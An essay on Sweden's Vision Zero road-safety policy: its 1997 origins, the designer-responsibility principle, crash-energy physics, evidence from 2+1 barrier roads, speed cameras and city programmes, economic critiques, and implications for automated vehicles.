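# Vision Zero and the Safe System approach as a model for AI safety

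## What Sweden decided in 1997 and whom it made responsible

Vision Zero (in Swedish, *Nollvisionen*) is a road-safety policy that Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, adopted on 9 October 1997. Its long-term goal is that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. It gives ultimate responsibility for this to the organisations that build, regulate and run the road system, rather than to road users. Other countries and many cities have since adopted versions of the policy. Developers of automated vehicles and writers on general-purpose AI (models, chatbots and agents usable for many tasks) have also looked to road safety for ideas.

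Road crashes kill about 1.3 million people a year worldwide and injure about 50 million, according to Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023) in *The Vision Zero Handbook*. The handbook is a very large collection of writing on the policy, but it is hardly neutral. Two of its four editors, Claes Tingvall and Matts-Åke Belin, worked on Vision Zero from the start at the Swedish Road Administration, the state agency then in charge of national roads. They also provide most of the insider account, Tingvall in *Vision Zero* (2023) and Belin in the chapter that follows. Tingvall warns that an initiator of the policy cannot write about it objectively.

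### The policy it replaced

Sweden had national road-safety goals before 1997. In 1982 parliament resolved that the total number of people killed and injured should steadily decline, with faster progress for vulnerable road users and special attention to children. Belin points out that because this goal combined deaths and injuries, a year with more deaths could still count as progress if minor injuries fell enough.

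The goals reflected a habit of weighing safety against travel time and cost. Planners had to justify safer roads in the budget like any other investment, and they accepted some number of deaths in exchange for mobility. They held individual road users responsible for safety. Behavioural researchers attributed about 90% of crashes to human factors, so the remedies were education, enforcement and campaigns. As late as 1993 the government described good road safety as ultimately a matter of road users' morals and attitudes, and the Road Administration's first safety director, the psychologist Kåre Rumar, built a strategy on changing how people felt about risk.

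The 90% figure is less informative than it looks because almost every crash has several contributing conditions, and which one an investigator calls "the cause" depends on what the investigator hopes to change. ÅF's *How dreams can become reality*, an engineering firm's history of the policy, describes a 1995 crash in which a car aquaplaned on the E4 motorway in southern Stockholm and slid until its roof struck a concrete foundation, killing five young people. An investigator looking for human error could ask how fast the driver took the wet road, while one looking for a way to prevent the deaths would notice that the concrete, the base of a lamp post, stood beside one of the country's busiest roads. Both answers can be true, but the concrete was the only one of the two conditions that the road agency could remove.

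### From a minister's question to a vote

Tingvall came to the Road Administration from the insurer Folksam, where he had studied injuries and designed child car seats. On 26 January 1995, by his account, the new minister of communications, Ines Uusmann, visited the agency and asked how many road deaths Sweden should have as its long-term target. Tingvall answered "Zero!" The room went quiet, because the whole agency worked by trading safety against travel time. Uusmann had a background in occupational health and safety, so Tingvall asked her why a road authority may risk lives to shorten travel times when an employer may not risk workers' lives to raise profits. She wanted to hear more, but that evening the agency's director general told Tingvall that a safety director who talked about zero would not last long.

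The director general left after a conflict with the minister, and his successor protected the project. Tingvall then presented the idea at the national road-safety conference in Tylösand without asking the agency's regional directors, who were furious. Uusmann introduced it to the public in a newspaper article in August 1995. The Swedish Transport Administration's *Origin and Background Vision Zero*, the official history, describes the preparation that followed: a committee drawn from several ministries, a Road Safety Year in 1996, two large seminars, and a ministry memorandum in 1997. More than 100 organisations commented on the memorandum, most of them favourably. The state's transport research institute, VTI, objected that the policy would waste resources by exempting safety from the usual weighing of costs.

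The bill reached parliament on 22 May 1997 and passed by 271 votes to 15. The 15 were Greens who supported Vision Zero but also wanted specific sub-goals, above all for children. Near-unanimity was fairly easy to reach, however, because parliament was approving a general direction more than specific measures. Belin, who sat on the government's task force, reports that officials had watered down the concrete proposals to win over other ministries and postponed most of them. Tingvall adds that no party dared to defend any long-term number other than zero, for fear of seeming cold-hearted.

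Government Bill 1996/97:137, "Vision Zero and the Traffic-Safe Society", set the goal of no deaths or serious injuries and required the design and function of the road system to adapt to it. The goal does not cover dented cars or light injuries, so a measure that produces more small collisions but fewer deaths counts as an improvement. ETSC's *Visions, Targets & Strategies* (1997), a newsletter from a European road-safety group, described the proposal before the vote and gave its ethical premise that it "can never be acceptable" for people to die or be seriously injured while moving within the road system. The bill also made the speed at which people may travel depend on the safety standard of roads and vehicles. Money spent on safety therefore also buys mobility, whereas planners had previously thought of safety as a restriction on it.

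### Why design must limit crash energy

The engineering argument starts from the fact that people misjudge distances, lose concentration and sometimes break rules, and that training reduces this but doesn't end it. Tingvall (1997) wrote in *The Zero Vision* that the road system's most serious problem is that a single wrong decision can be a matter of life or death for several people, whereas more mature systems of people and machines are built to tolerate error.

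An error does not injure anyone by itself. Injury occurs when a crash delivers more mechanical energy to a body than the body can withstand, an idea that Tingvall's team took from the American safety researcher William Haddon. A moving car carries kinetic energy of

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. Speed enters as a square, so modest changes matter a great deal. The same car at 30 km/h carries (30/50)² = 0.36 of the energy it has at 50 km/h. A driver who slows down by 40% has got rid of 64% of the energy.

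The force that energy exerts on a person depends on the distance over which the person stops. Average deceleration equals v²/2d, where v is the initial speed and d is the stopping distance. If a belted occupant travelling at 50 km/h stops over 60 cm, as the front of the car crumples and the belt stretches, the average deceleration is about 16 times gravity. An unbelted occupant who hits the dashboard at the same speed and stops within 6 cm undergoes ten times that deceleration. Designers can therefore protect people by lowering the speed at which they hit hard objects, lengthening the distance over which they stop, or keeping them away from hard objects. Pedestrians have no crumple zone, so designers can protect them mostly by lowering vehicle speeds and separating them from traffic.

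Tingvall dates his understanding of this to early 1995, when he happened to walk past a researcher's presentation on roundabouts. Compared with an ordinary intersection, a roundabout cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90%, but it did little or nothing to reduce crashes with minor injuries. Drivers still made mistakes, but the roundabout changed the speed and angle of collisions, and modern cars could protect their occupants in those that remained.

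From this reasoning the team derived a maximum speed for each kind of conflict. These are the values that Tingvall gives, with the energy of the same car relative to 50 km/h:

| Conflict that the road allows | Highest speed | Relative energy |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and pedestrians mix | 30 km/h | 0.36 |
| Cars cross paths at an ordinary intersection | 50 km/h | 1 |
| Cars meet head-on, with no median barrier | 70 km/h | 1.96 |
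| A median barrier separates the two directions | 100 km/h or more | 4 or more |

The figures hold only if the car has the best crash protection of the time (four stars in consumer tests), its occupants wear seat belts, and the driver is sober and within the speed limit. Tingvall admits that the model was hard to validate against real crashes, but it clearly implied that a road authority must divide a road before letting traffic exceed 70 km/h. That requirement led to the 2+1 road, a three-lane road whose middle lane alternates between the two directions for overtaking. In Sweden, a cable barrier usually separates the directions.

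Later vehicle technology fits the same model. Braking at full force for one second slows a car by about 35 km/h, so a car travelling at 65 km/h that brakes automatically one second before impact hits at about 30 km/h. The aim is to control speed at impact, which the road, the car and the driver can each help lower.

### Who is responsible for what

If design decides whether an error kills, then responsibility has to reach the people who design. The policy calls them *system designers*, and the term covers far more than engineers. It takes in road authorities, carmakers, legislators, hauliers, taxi companies and other organisations that shape the design, operation or use of the road system. Belin sets out the division of responsibility in three rules:

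1. System designers have the ultimate responsibility for the design, upkeep and use of the road system, and therefore for how safe it is.
2. Road users must follow the traffic rules and show consideration and judgement.
3. If road users fail to do so, whether from ignorance, inability or some other reason, and injuries result or threaten, system designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

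The last rule makes the policy unusual. It requires the road authority to treat speeding as evidence about the road and respond with, say, a narrower lane, a camera or a barrier. Elsewhere, an authority could blame the driver for ignoring the speed limit and do nothing more. The rule was contentious from the beginning. Tingvall recalls that the sentence stating it was in officials' draft of the memorandum on some days and missing on others.

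The three rules can seem to make both parties responsible for the same thing because the word has two meanings. *Blame responsibility* means being at fault for a harm that has happened. *Task responsibility* means having a duty to prevent future harm, whoever was at fault. Some philosophers call the first kind backward-looking and the second forward-looking, and Tingvall uses those terms for the change he wanted. Suppose a driver runs a red light and kills a cyclist. A court can rightly blame the driver, who also has a duty never to do it again. But that driver cannot stop the next person from running the same light. Only the authority that owns the intersection can replace it with a roundabout, so that task belongs to the authority, even though it did nothing a court would call wrong.

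In such a case the designer's new duty does not reduce the driver's, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people must divide. Nor does the distinction permanently free designers from blame, since anyone who neglects their task can be blamed. Organisations sense this, and it can make them defensive. After the E4 crash, a regional director of the Road Administration focused on guilt for that crash rather than on preventing the next one. The director wanted to put the lamp post back on an identical concrete foundation, believing that leaving it out would amount to the agency blaming itself and would distress the staff. Tingvall objected sharply, and the agency dropped the plan.

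### A duty that never became law

The division of responsibility is official policy, but Swedish law does not yet match it. Tingvall's team at first drafted five ethical rules, modelled on medical ethics, instead of asking for legislation. The rules included that designers must always use the best solution known and that whoever is responsible for the system's design is responsible for every death. Professional conscience was meant to enforce the rules, as legal sanctions do in the workplace.

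The Swedish government inquiry *Ett gemensamt ansvar för trafiksäkerheten* ("A shared responsibility for road safety", 2000) devoted a chapter to the concept of the system designer. According to Tingvall, two inquiries proposed binding rules for designers, but very little of what they proposed reached parliament. *Nollvisionen* traces the attempt to make such rules law from 1997 to 2009. Support for the principle had been nearly universal, but it broke down over the law because every road user would share the benefits while a few road authorities would bear the costs. The study nevertheless questions whether this was a failure of implementation, since other instruments, such as purchasing rules for public agencies and an EU directive on major roads, had meanwhile placed more requirements on designers.

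That is a fair point about outcomes, but drivers still have stricter legal duties than those who provide the road. Lie and Tingvall (2024), in *Are crash causation studies the best way to understand system failures*, compare Swedish road rules with occupational safety law and discuss why the preventive approach has been neither legislated nor even generally accepted. They recommend that investigators stop using the term "causation", because the search for a single cause draws attention away from seat belts, speed limits, roundabouts and barriers. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, on which many countries base their traffic law, requires drivers always to be able to stop within the visible distance and short of any foreseeable obstruction. Tingvall considers this impossible to obey in ordinary traffic and finds no comparable rules for those who provide the road.

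The comparison with the workplace, which persuaded Uusmann, is imperfect. A factory has one employer whom an inspector can summon, but a road involves a municipality or state agency, vehicle manufacturers, hauliers, police and parliament, and each can reasonably say that the others had more control. Reforms in 2009 and 2010 created two new transport agencies, and by the Swedish Transport Administration's own account it was at first unclear which organisation was meant to lead the work towards Vision Zero. The government settled the matter in 2016. Political will has also varied when a duty would fall on a particular industry. In 2005 a Social Democratic government announced a bill to require alcohol interlocks, which stop a drunk driver from starting the engine, in all new cars by 2012. The government that took office the next year abandoned it, as Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues record.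 By 2023 Tingvall was asking whether ethical rules had been enough, and suggesting a legal "duty of care" for everyone who provides roads, vehicles or transport services.

### The Safe System approach and its Dutch relative

Outside Sweden, the same ideas are often called the *Safe System approach*, which means designing roads, vehicles and speeds together so that ordinary human mistakes do not kill or seriously injure anyone. Tingvall, who moved to Melbourne in 1998, says that the head of the road agency in the Australian state of Victoria heard a presentation of Vision Zero and "immediately hated the whole idea", so the agency's safety director, or someone on his staff, found a less provocative name. Tingvall and Haworth (1999) presented the Swedish case to a Victorian audience in *Vision Zero*, a paper for a Melbourne conference. They argued that safety cannot be traded for mobility.

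Tingvall regards "Vision Zero" and "Safe System" as synonyms. Distinguishing them is useful, though, because an agency can adopt the Safe System method without the Vision Zero commitment. It can build roundabouts and lower speeds while still setting a target well above zero deaths and telling drivers that crashes are their fault. Vision Zero adds the principle that no number of deaths above zero is satisfactory, and the rule that designers must act again when users fail.

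The Netherlands has a similar approach to Vision Zero, called Sustainable Safety. The European Commission's definition takes human error and human tolerance as the standard for the whole system. Roads fit people's limitations, vehicles simplify driving and protect those they might hit, and road users receive proper education and regular checks on their behaviour. The aim is to prevent crashes rather than to treat places where they have already happened. The later version of Sustainable Safety takes its maximum speeds from those that Tingvall and Haworth proposed. The Dutch definition emphasises education and enforcement more than Swedish accounts usually do, but the core physical principles are the same.

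### Whether zero is a rational goal

When the memorandum went out for comment, the county council of Jämtland and the municipality of Täby called Vision Zero unrealistic. Björn Rosengren, the minister responsible for transport from 1998, likewise saw it as a utopia that could at best serve as a benchmark. The objection is serious because goals exist to guide and motivate people. If an agency's staff know that they will miss the goal every year whatever they do, they may stop trying, and they cannot use the goal to tell a good year from a bad one.

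Defenders reply that a goal needs to be approachable but not fully attainable. No police force expects to abolish manslaughter, yet none sets an optimal number of killings. It treats each one as a failure and does what its resources allow. Vision Zero treats road deaths the same way. It still allows compromises with cost and travel time, but counts them as temporary shortfalls that someone must later fix, whereas the older policy could call the same compromise optimal and require nothing further. Tingvall goes further and says that zero was always less a target than a statement of what a provider owes to people whose lives depend on it.

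This answers the charge of irrationality, but a target of zero gives a road authority only a direction and a stopping point, not a pace or an order of priorities. Sweden had to set those separately. Trafikutskottet's *Trafiksäkerhet m.m*, a report from parliament's transport committee in its 1999/2000 session, lists the interim targets: at least 50% fewer deaths by 2007 than in 1996, and no more than 400 deaths and 3,700 serious injuries in 2000. Rosengren worked towards the 2000 target despite his doubts. The Greens had been right that the vision needed sub-goals. The favourite question of the policy's advocates, how many child deaths a year would be acceptable, also settles less than they suppose. Everyone answers "none", but people who agree on that can still disagree about how much to spend on the next barrier, which is where the economists' objection begins.

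### Whether safer roads make careless drivers

The other early objection was moral. If the state says that designers are ultimately responsible, citizens may conclude that they themselves are not. Opponents raised the same worry in 1880, when a British government proposed that employers should compensate injured workers. The philosopher Thomas Hill Green, in a passage that Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues reprint, summarized their case as a claim that protecting grown men would "weaken their self-reliance". Hardly anyone now objects to machine guards on those grounds.

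In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers on behavioural adaptation argued that people respond to a safer road by driving faster or paying less attention. A few went further and argued for *risk homeostasis*, the theory that drivers return to the level of risk they are willing to take, so engineering improvements achieve nothing in the end. Rumar's strategy of changing attitudes rested largely on this research, and Vision Zero deliberately broke with it.

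Tingvall dismisses risk compensation as a theory that nobody ever validated, which is too quick if he means that drivers never adapt. A device that takes over part of the driving for the whole journey, such as automatic collision avoidance, can plausibly make a driver less attentive, as automation has done to some pilots. It is hard to see how an alcohol interlock could do so, since it only checks the driver before the engine starts. The objection has to be tested separately for each measure, and it is weakest against measures that protect people even when drivers are careless. A median barrier, for example, makes a head-on collision with a lorry unlikely even if drivers speed up because of it.

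Both sides can find some support in Sweden's experience. In 2004 the government told parliament that compliance was getting worse, especially on speeding and drink-driving, and proposed automated speed cameras and tougher penalties. Nothing in the record ties this decline to the new division of responsibility, though a critic could see it as carelessness that the policy had invited. Few drivers can have known about the new division in any detail, and it left all their legal duties in force. The government's response also followed the policy's own logic, which required those who ran the system to do more when road users broke the rules.

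## What the road-safety evidence shows

Vision Zero rests on a factual prediction as well as a moral claim. If a road authority limits the energy of crashes, deaths should fall even though drivers keep making mistakes. Studies of single measures can test this prediction fairly directly, because researchers can compare a rebuilt road with the same road before the work and with roads that were not rebuilt. National and city records are harder to interpret because cars, traffic and the economy change at the same time.

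### 2+1 roads with cable barriers

In the 1990s almost 100 people a year died on Sweden's 13-metre-wide main roads, mostly in head-on crashes or after running off the road. The Road Administration could not afford to turn all these roads into motorways, so from 1998 it fitted 2+1 lanes and a cable barrier into the existing width. In its feasibility study, the agency expected this to reduce deaths and severe injuries by 20–30%, or perhaps 50%.

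Berdica, Bergh and Carlsson, in *2+1 Roads with Cable Barriers*, counted casualties up to July 2003 on 25 of these roads, 380 km in all. For comparison they used the agency's prediction model, which estimates casualties on an ordinary road of the same class with the same traffic. The counts leave out junctions:

| | Predicted for the old design | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All injuries | 369 | 346 |
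| Deaths and severe injuries | 110.6 | 54 |
| Deaths | 28.3 | 2 |

Crashes became more common. They were about 45% more frequent than predicted on the nine roads with complete records, largely because cars kept hitting the cable. On one stretch of the E4, cars hit it about 300 times in five years. Deaths still nearly disappeared, as expected from the energy argument. Only one of the 54 deaths and severe injuries came from a head-on crash, while 34 came from single-vehicle crashes, typically cars that ran off to the right, away from the cable.

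This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the new design, because the model assumed untreated roadsides and many of these roads had better ones before the conversion. Against a fairer baseline, deaths and severe injuries fell by 46%, not 51%. The agency also cleared trees and rocks and laid new surfaces, so the cable alone does not explain the fall. A later evaluation, which Vadeby summarises in *Results* for the research institute VTI, found that deaths fell by 77%. Deaths and serious injuries together fell by 51% on roads with a 110 km/h limit and by 63% on those with a 90 km/h limit.

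Simpler before-and-after studies face a problem called *regression to the mean*, the tendency of a place chosen for an unusually bad record to improve even if nobody does anything. Suppose 100 identical roads average four serious injuries a year, and by bad luck a few of them have eight one year. If an authority puts barriers on those few, they will probably have about four the next year even if the barriers are useless. *A compendium providing a summary of the current knowledge on the implementation* (Frith, 2020), a review of narrow median barriers, reports no head-on crashes on New Zealand's Centennial Highway in the five years after the authority installed a barrier. But the road had a record of serious head-on crashes, so regression to the mean is hard to rule out, and its speed limit dropped from 100 to 80 km/h at the same time.

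*Säker framkomlighet* ("Safe accessibility"; Vadeby and Björketun, 2016) estimated the effect of rebuilding on 15 narrower 2+1 roads, most of them converted from ordinary roads about 9 metres wide. Before the rebuilding, 70 people died or were seriously injured between junctions. The period afterwards was shorter and had 56% as much traffic, so the expected number at unchanged risk was about 39. Sweden's other rural state roads also became safer over that time, which lowers the expected number to 28. The actual number was 8, which is 71% below that, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 92%.

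They then corrected for regression to the mean with a rough version of a method called *empirical Bayes*, which blends a road's own record with the normal record for its type:

adjusted count = v × expected + (1 − v) × observed, where v = 1 / (1 + 0.1 × expected)

A small expected count makes v large, so the method gives a road's own record less weight where chance affects it more. Here the correction changed almost nothing, because the authority had not picked unusually bad roads. Their casualty rate before the work was 0.0374 per million vehicle-kilometres, against a norm of 0.0376.

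Eight casualties is still a small number, and police reporting of injuries was poor in 2014. With data only up to 2013, the fall is 63%. The estimate that includes junctions has a larger weakness. Its headline figure is a 62% fall, but this leaves out one crash that involved a suspected drunk driver and seriously injured six people. With that crash included, the fall is 44%. Vadeby and Björketun report both figures, but the lower one is the better test of a policy meant to protect people even when drivers misbehave.

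The same evaluation covers 2+1 roads with painted medians and rumble strips instead of cables. Deaths and serious injuries there fell by 29%, though that could be due to chance. Correcting for regression to the mean raised the figure to 44%, because these roads had unusually few deaths and serious injuries beforehand. Paint does not stop a car from crossing into oncoming traffic, so the larger fall on the cable roads is some evidence that the barrier itself matters. Drivers could also go faster on 14 of the 15 cable roads, where the limit rose from 90 to 100 km/h.

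### Speed cameras and lower limits

Authorities often put speed cameras where people have recently crashed, so regression to the mean is a bigger problem here. Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019), in *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, note that earlier estimates ranged from no effect to a 55% reduction. They matched English camera sites with similar sites that had no camera, then combined a model of where authorities install cameras with a model of what determines collisions. Their estimate is sound if either model is right. They found 15% fewer collisions, minor and serious combined.

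Swedish speed cameras appear to reduce deaths more than serious injuries. In *Speed Cameras in Sweden*, Vadeby and Howard used empirical Bayes and a control group of roads without cameras. Deaths fell by 39%, and deaths and serious injuries together fell by 19%. The 15% fall in serious injuries alone was not statistically significant. This pattern is physically plausible because some people who would have died in a faster impact may instead survive with serious injuries. Average speeds fell by only 3.5 km/h, and the effect had almost disappeared by 5 km past a camera.

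Høye's *Speed cameras reduce the number of severe accidents by half* provides weaker evidence from Norway than its title suggests. Deaths and severe injuries fell by 24% across all cameras installed from 2000 to 2010, but this was not statistically significant. The fall of about half applies only to cameras installed from 2004. Høye attributes the difference to better criteria for choosing sites, which is plausible, but a subgroup result needs more caution than one from the whole sample.

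Sweden also reviewed its rural speed limits in 2008 and 2009, lowering them mainly on poor two-lane roads and raising them on safer ones. Vadeby reports 17 fewer deaths a year, 14 of them on roads where the limit went from 90 to 80 km/h. Serious injuries increased by 15 a year on motorways where the limit rose from 110 to 120 km/h. According to ScienceNordic, serious injuries did not fall overall, which puzzled the researchers.

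The Swedish results for towns cover only speed, not injuries. After municipalities lowered their limits, average speed fell by 2–3 km/h from 43 km/h, and more drivers broke the limit in the short term. *Effect of 20 mph traffic speed zones on road injuries in London* (Grundy et al., 2009) compared roads before and after they became 20 mph (32 km/h) zones, adjusting for the citywide trend. Casualties fell by about 42%, with no sign that crashes had moved to neighbouring streets. The data covered 1986 to 2006, so a single year with unusually many crashes is less likely to have distorted the result. But the zones generally had speed humps or other physical changes, so one cannot expect the same reduction from new signs alone.

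### Sweden's record against its targets

Official statistics give 541 road deaths in Sweden in 1997. The government's interim targets make it possible to judge what followed:

| Target year | Maximum deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 400 | 591 |
| 2007 | about 270 | 471 |
| 2020 | 220 | 204 |
| 2030 | 133 | about 210 in 2024 |

Sweden missed the first two targets by a wide margin, and deaths rose in the first three years. It met the 2020 target, and the pandemic explains little of that, since the count was already 221 in 2019. The official count has excluded suicides since 2010, which helped slightly. To reach the 2030 target from the 2024 level, deaths would have to fall by about 7% a year.

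Sweden's road deaths fell by 62%, from 541 to 204, but the policy may not have caused all of that fall. *Is prevention of suicide worth less?*, a study of how people value preventing different kinds of death, calls the traffic policy very successful, citing a fall of close to half. Great Britain is a useful comparison because it had no national Vision Zero policy in this period and started from almost the same death rate, about six per 100,000 people. Its deaths fell by 18% from 1997 to 2007, while Sweden's fell by 13%. By 2019 Sweden was ahead, with a fall of 59% against Britain's 51%. Spain did about as well as Sweden between 1997 and 2010, when its deaths fell by more than half.

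These comparisons suggest that a country doesn't need a goal of zero to make rapid progress. They are weaker evidence about the Safe System approach, because Britain also used cameras, safer road layouts and numerical targets. They also don't show how much Sweden's policy contributed to its own progress. Safer cars reached all these countries, and Sweden's Road Administration had helped to found Euro NCAP, the crash-test programme that pushed European carmakers to improve. If Swedish policy made cars safer across Europe, comparing Sweden with Britain would understate its effect.

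The economy also affects road deaths. Sweden's steepest fall, from 471 deaths in 2007 to 266 in 2010, coincided with the financial crisis. Deaths in the United States fell by about 20% over the same years without a national zero-deaths policy. People drive less in a recession, and young men, who have the most crashes, tend to lose work first.

Studies of single measures are a better way to estimate the policy's share of the fall in deaths. If Sweden had converted all its old 13-metre roads and cut deaths there by 77%, it would have saved about 75 lives a year. The review of rural speed limits adds 17, which brings the total to roughly a quarter of the fall in annual deaths from 1997 to 2020. Cameras, roundabouts and other measures would add to this, though their effects overlap. The policy therefore probably saved many lives, but the national total does not show how many.

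Death counts also leave out serious injuries, which Vision Zero aims to eliminate too. In *Incidence of seriously injured road users in a Swedish region, 2003–2014*, Värnild, Larm and Tillgren (2019) ask whether Vision Zero serves everyone, since authorities have used it mainly to prevent deaths among car occupants. Another regional study, *Factors related to the increasing number of seriously injured cyclists and pedestrians*, covers 2003 to 2017, and its main finding is that increase. Cable barriers, which protect car occupants, don't help cyclists who fall on icy paths.

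### Cities that adopted the name

New York City adopted Vision Zero in 2014. It lowered its default speed limit from 30 to 25 mph that year, rebuilt dangerous streets and put speed cameras near schools. Road deaths in the city fell from about 300 in 2013 to just over 200 in 2018, while deaths across the United States rose by about 12%. The city's deaths then climbed to about 275 in 2021 and were still around 250 in 2024. In 2025 there were about 205, close to the 2018 low.

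New York's measured progress depends heavily on the starting year. The city had only about 250 traffic deaths in 2011, so 2013 was an unusually bad year, and some of the early improvement was probably regression to the mean. Measured from 2011, deaths had not fallen by 2024, and had fallen by less than a fifth by 2025. Another low year or two would make that fall much more convincing.

Los Angeles adopted Vision Zero in 2015 and aimed for zero deaths by 2025. Fewer than 200 people died on its roads in 2015, but more than 300 did in 2023. Supporters of Vision Zero usually explain such cases by saying that the city adopted the slogan but not the road design and speed limits. They have a good case in Los Angeles. In 2017 the city removed traffic lanes in the Playa del Rey district to slow drivers down, then put them back after commuters protested. The city had also made itself responsible for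 a result without having all the powers it needed to achieve it, because California law tied speed limits largely to how fast people already drove and did not allow cities to use speed cameras until 2023.

Sweden's suicide policy provides similar evidence. Parliament adopted a zero goal for suicide in 2008, modelled on the road policy, but *Is prevention of suicide worth less?* reports that the number of suicides stayed more or less constant. Announcing a zero goal evidently does little by itself. Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues accept this and write that the effects appear when an authority applies the policy systematically.

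This explanation makes it impossible for any result to count against Vision Zero, because supporters can credit the policy when deaths fall and say the city did not really apply it when they rise. In New York City, road deaths rose by about a third between 2018 and 2021, even as the state let the city expand its cameras from 140 school zones to 750. It is reasonable to blame the pandemic, when American drivers sped more on emptier roads and deaths rose nationally. But anyone who accepts that explanation should also accept that outside events account for part of the improvement in good years.

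The explanation can be tested if a city states in advance which streets it will change, how it will change them, and what it expects to happen there. Barcelona did something close to this with ten red-light cameras in 2008. According to *25 years of providing evidence on road safety interventions at the city level*, the cameras had no effect on injuries or injury crashes after 27 months, and the city decided not to install more.

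### Whether the money would save more lives elsewhere

Rune Elvik, of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, argued in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999) that even measures that work can cost too much. A society has limited resources, and each further road death is likely to cost more to prevent than the last. If a government pursues zero road deaths regardless of cost, it will have less to spend on preventing other deaths, and total mortality could rise. Elvik's objection is forceful because he accepts the aim of saving lives and questions only whether Vision Zero serves it.

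Saving a life by converting a road to a safer design can cost more where traffic is light. In Swedish planning figures, Vadeby and Björketun list a death rate of 4.95 per billion vehicle-kilometres on an ordinary 90 km/h road and 0.43 on a narrow 2+1 road. At those rates, an authority would have to convert about 61 km of road to prevent one death a year if the road carries 10,000 vehicles a day, and about 610 km if it carries 1,000. If each kilometre costs the same, a life saved on the quieter road costs ten times as much.

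Defenders reply that Vision Zero leaves room for compromises with cost. Tingvall's 1997 paper allows an authority to skip a measure when a more cost-effective one would bring the same safety benefit. This rules out waste within road safety, but it does not answer Elvik's question of how much a government should spend on roads rather than hospitals. Defenders also point out that societies demand extremely safe aircraft and trains without asking whether each precaution is worth its price. Road users can fairly complain of a double standard, although an economist could answer that aviation spends too much on safety.

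A better reply is that the price of safety can fall. Berdica and colleagues estimate that a 2+1 road with a cable barrier prevents 65–75% of deaths, compared with 80% for a full motorway, and costs much less. The Road Administration turned to this design because its traditional roads met neither its budget nor its safety targets. An ambitious goal can lead engineers to cheaper solutions, but here the tight budget did too, so the example also supports Elvik's insistence on counting costs.

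His argument also depends on there being a better use for the money. Suicide prevention is one candidate, since 1,134 people in Sweden died by suicide in 2016 and 259 died in traffic. But a larger problem isn't necessarily cheaper to reduce, and Sweden's suicide numbers had barely changed since 2008. Before moving money from barriers to suicide prevention, a government needs to know what a prevention measure costs and how many deaths it prevents, based on evidence as good as that for barriers.

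## Automated vehicles and the duty of their designers

Writers have applied Vision Zero to AI most directly in driving. In an automated vehicle, software does some or all of the driving. Several American cities already have robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

### When the carmaker also designs the driver

*Automated Vehicles* (Lie, Tingvall and colleagues, 2022) describes automation as a gradual transfer of tasks from the driver to the car. Drivers first take their feet off the pedals, then their hands off the wheel, and finally their eyes off the road. By then, the carmaker has in effect designed the driver as well as the car. Vision Zero still expects road users to follow the rules, but a robotaxi passenger has few to follow beyond wearing a seat belt, so most of that duty passes to the company too.

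The company is also better able than a human driver to fulfil this duty. If it finds a fault in its software, it can fix it across the fleet, whereas nobody can correct a misjudgement in every human driver. However, a bad update can spread a new fault just as quickly.

Accepting blame for crashes is a smaller commitment than committing to prevent them. Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, treats the policy question of who is responsible for a crash as nearly settled, because two manufacturers had promised to accept responsibility. Such a promise helps victims get compensation, but it leaves open what the manufacturer must do to prevent the next crash. Lundgren accepts that responsibility for prevention may still matter, and ties it to how safe the vehicles must be.

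Lie and colleagues extend Vision Zero's central principle from failing humans to "failing machines". Software can misread situations that people handle easily, even though it doesn't get drunk or tired. Lie and colleagues therefore want automated cars to keep the crash protection of ordinary cars, and to keep emergency systems separate from the normal driving software so that one fault is less likely to disable both. People will also behave unsafely in new ways. Hansson, Belin and Lundgren (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that pedestrians may step out in front of a car because they trust it to brake, and that children travelling alone may not wear seat belts. On the Swedish view, a company that can foresee such behaviour has to design for it.

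Lie and colleagues also expect automated cars to be slow. The Vienna Convention's demand that drivers be able to stop short of any foreseeable obstruction, which people routinely ignore, would bind software in earnest. A car needs a stopping distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its deceleration. Suppose a car reacts in half a second, brakes at 5 m/s² and can see only 15 metres past a parked bus. It must go no faster than 36 km/h, since at 50 km/h it would need about 26 metres. The public may also expect automated cars never to crash at all, a stricter goal than Vision Zero's, and one that would slow them further.

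For these reasons Lie and colleagues doubt that Vision Zero needs full automation. They estimate that Swedish road deaths would fall by at least 25% if nobody sped, and by another 25% if nobody drove drunk, and existing technology could prevent most of both. One of the four worked for Veoneer, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, and so had a commercial reason to prefer assisting drivers to replacing them. But their view has support elsewhere. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) points out that Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death.

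### Whether better braking can replace lower speeds

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argued in *Can Roadway Accidents be Eliminated without Compromising Traffic Throughput?* that cars could nearly eliminate crashes without slowing traffic. They objected that cutting a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h adds about 66% to travel time. That is right for a car moving steadily at the limit, which would take 6 minutes rather than 3.6 to cover 3 km. The increase is smaller in a town, because drivers also spend time at lights and in queues, whatever the limit.

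Ordinary automatic emergency braking divides the gap to the car in front by the closing speed, and brakes hard when the result falls to a second or two. This makes it nearly blind to tailgating. If a car at 36 km/h is gaining on the next one by only 0.01 m/s, a system with a two-second threshold won't react until the gap is 2 cm. Mobileye's model asks instead whether the rear car could stop in time if the front car suddenly braked. In a simplified version, with both cars at speed v, the safe gap is

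d = vt + v²/2r − v²/2f

where t is the rear car's reaction time, r the braking it can count on and f the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. At 36 km/h, with a one-second reaction and values of 4 and 8 m/s², the gap is about 16 metres. When the gap gets shorter than that, the car starts to brake early and gently.

A car that obeys this rule provably will not hit the car in front, as long as that car never brakes harder than the model assumes. The wider claim, that about 99% of all crashes would disappear, is much less secure. It assumes that every car complies, that the equipment fails in only one dangerous situation in 100, and that the driver remains "active and responsible". The 99% figure largely restates the assumed 1% failure rate. Vision Zero also set out to avoid relying on attentive drivers. Lower speeds still protect people when the driver and the equipment both fail.

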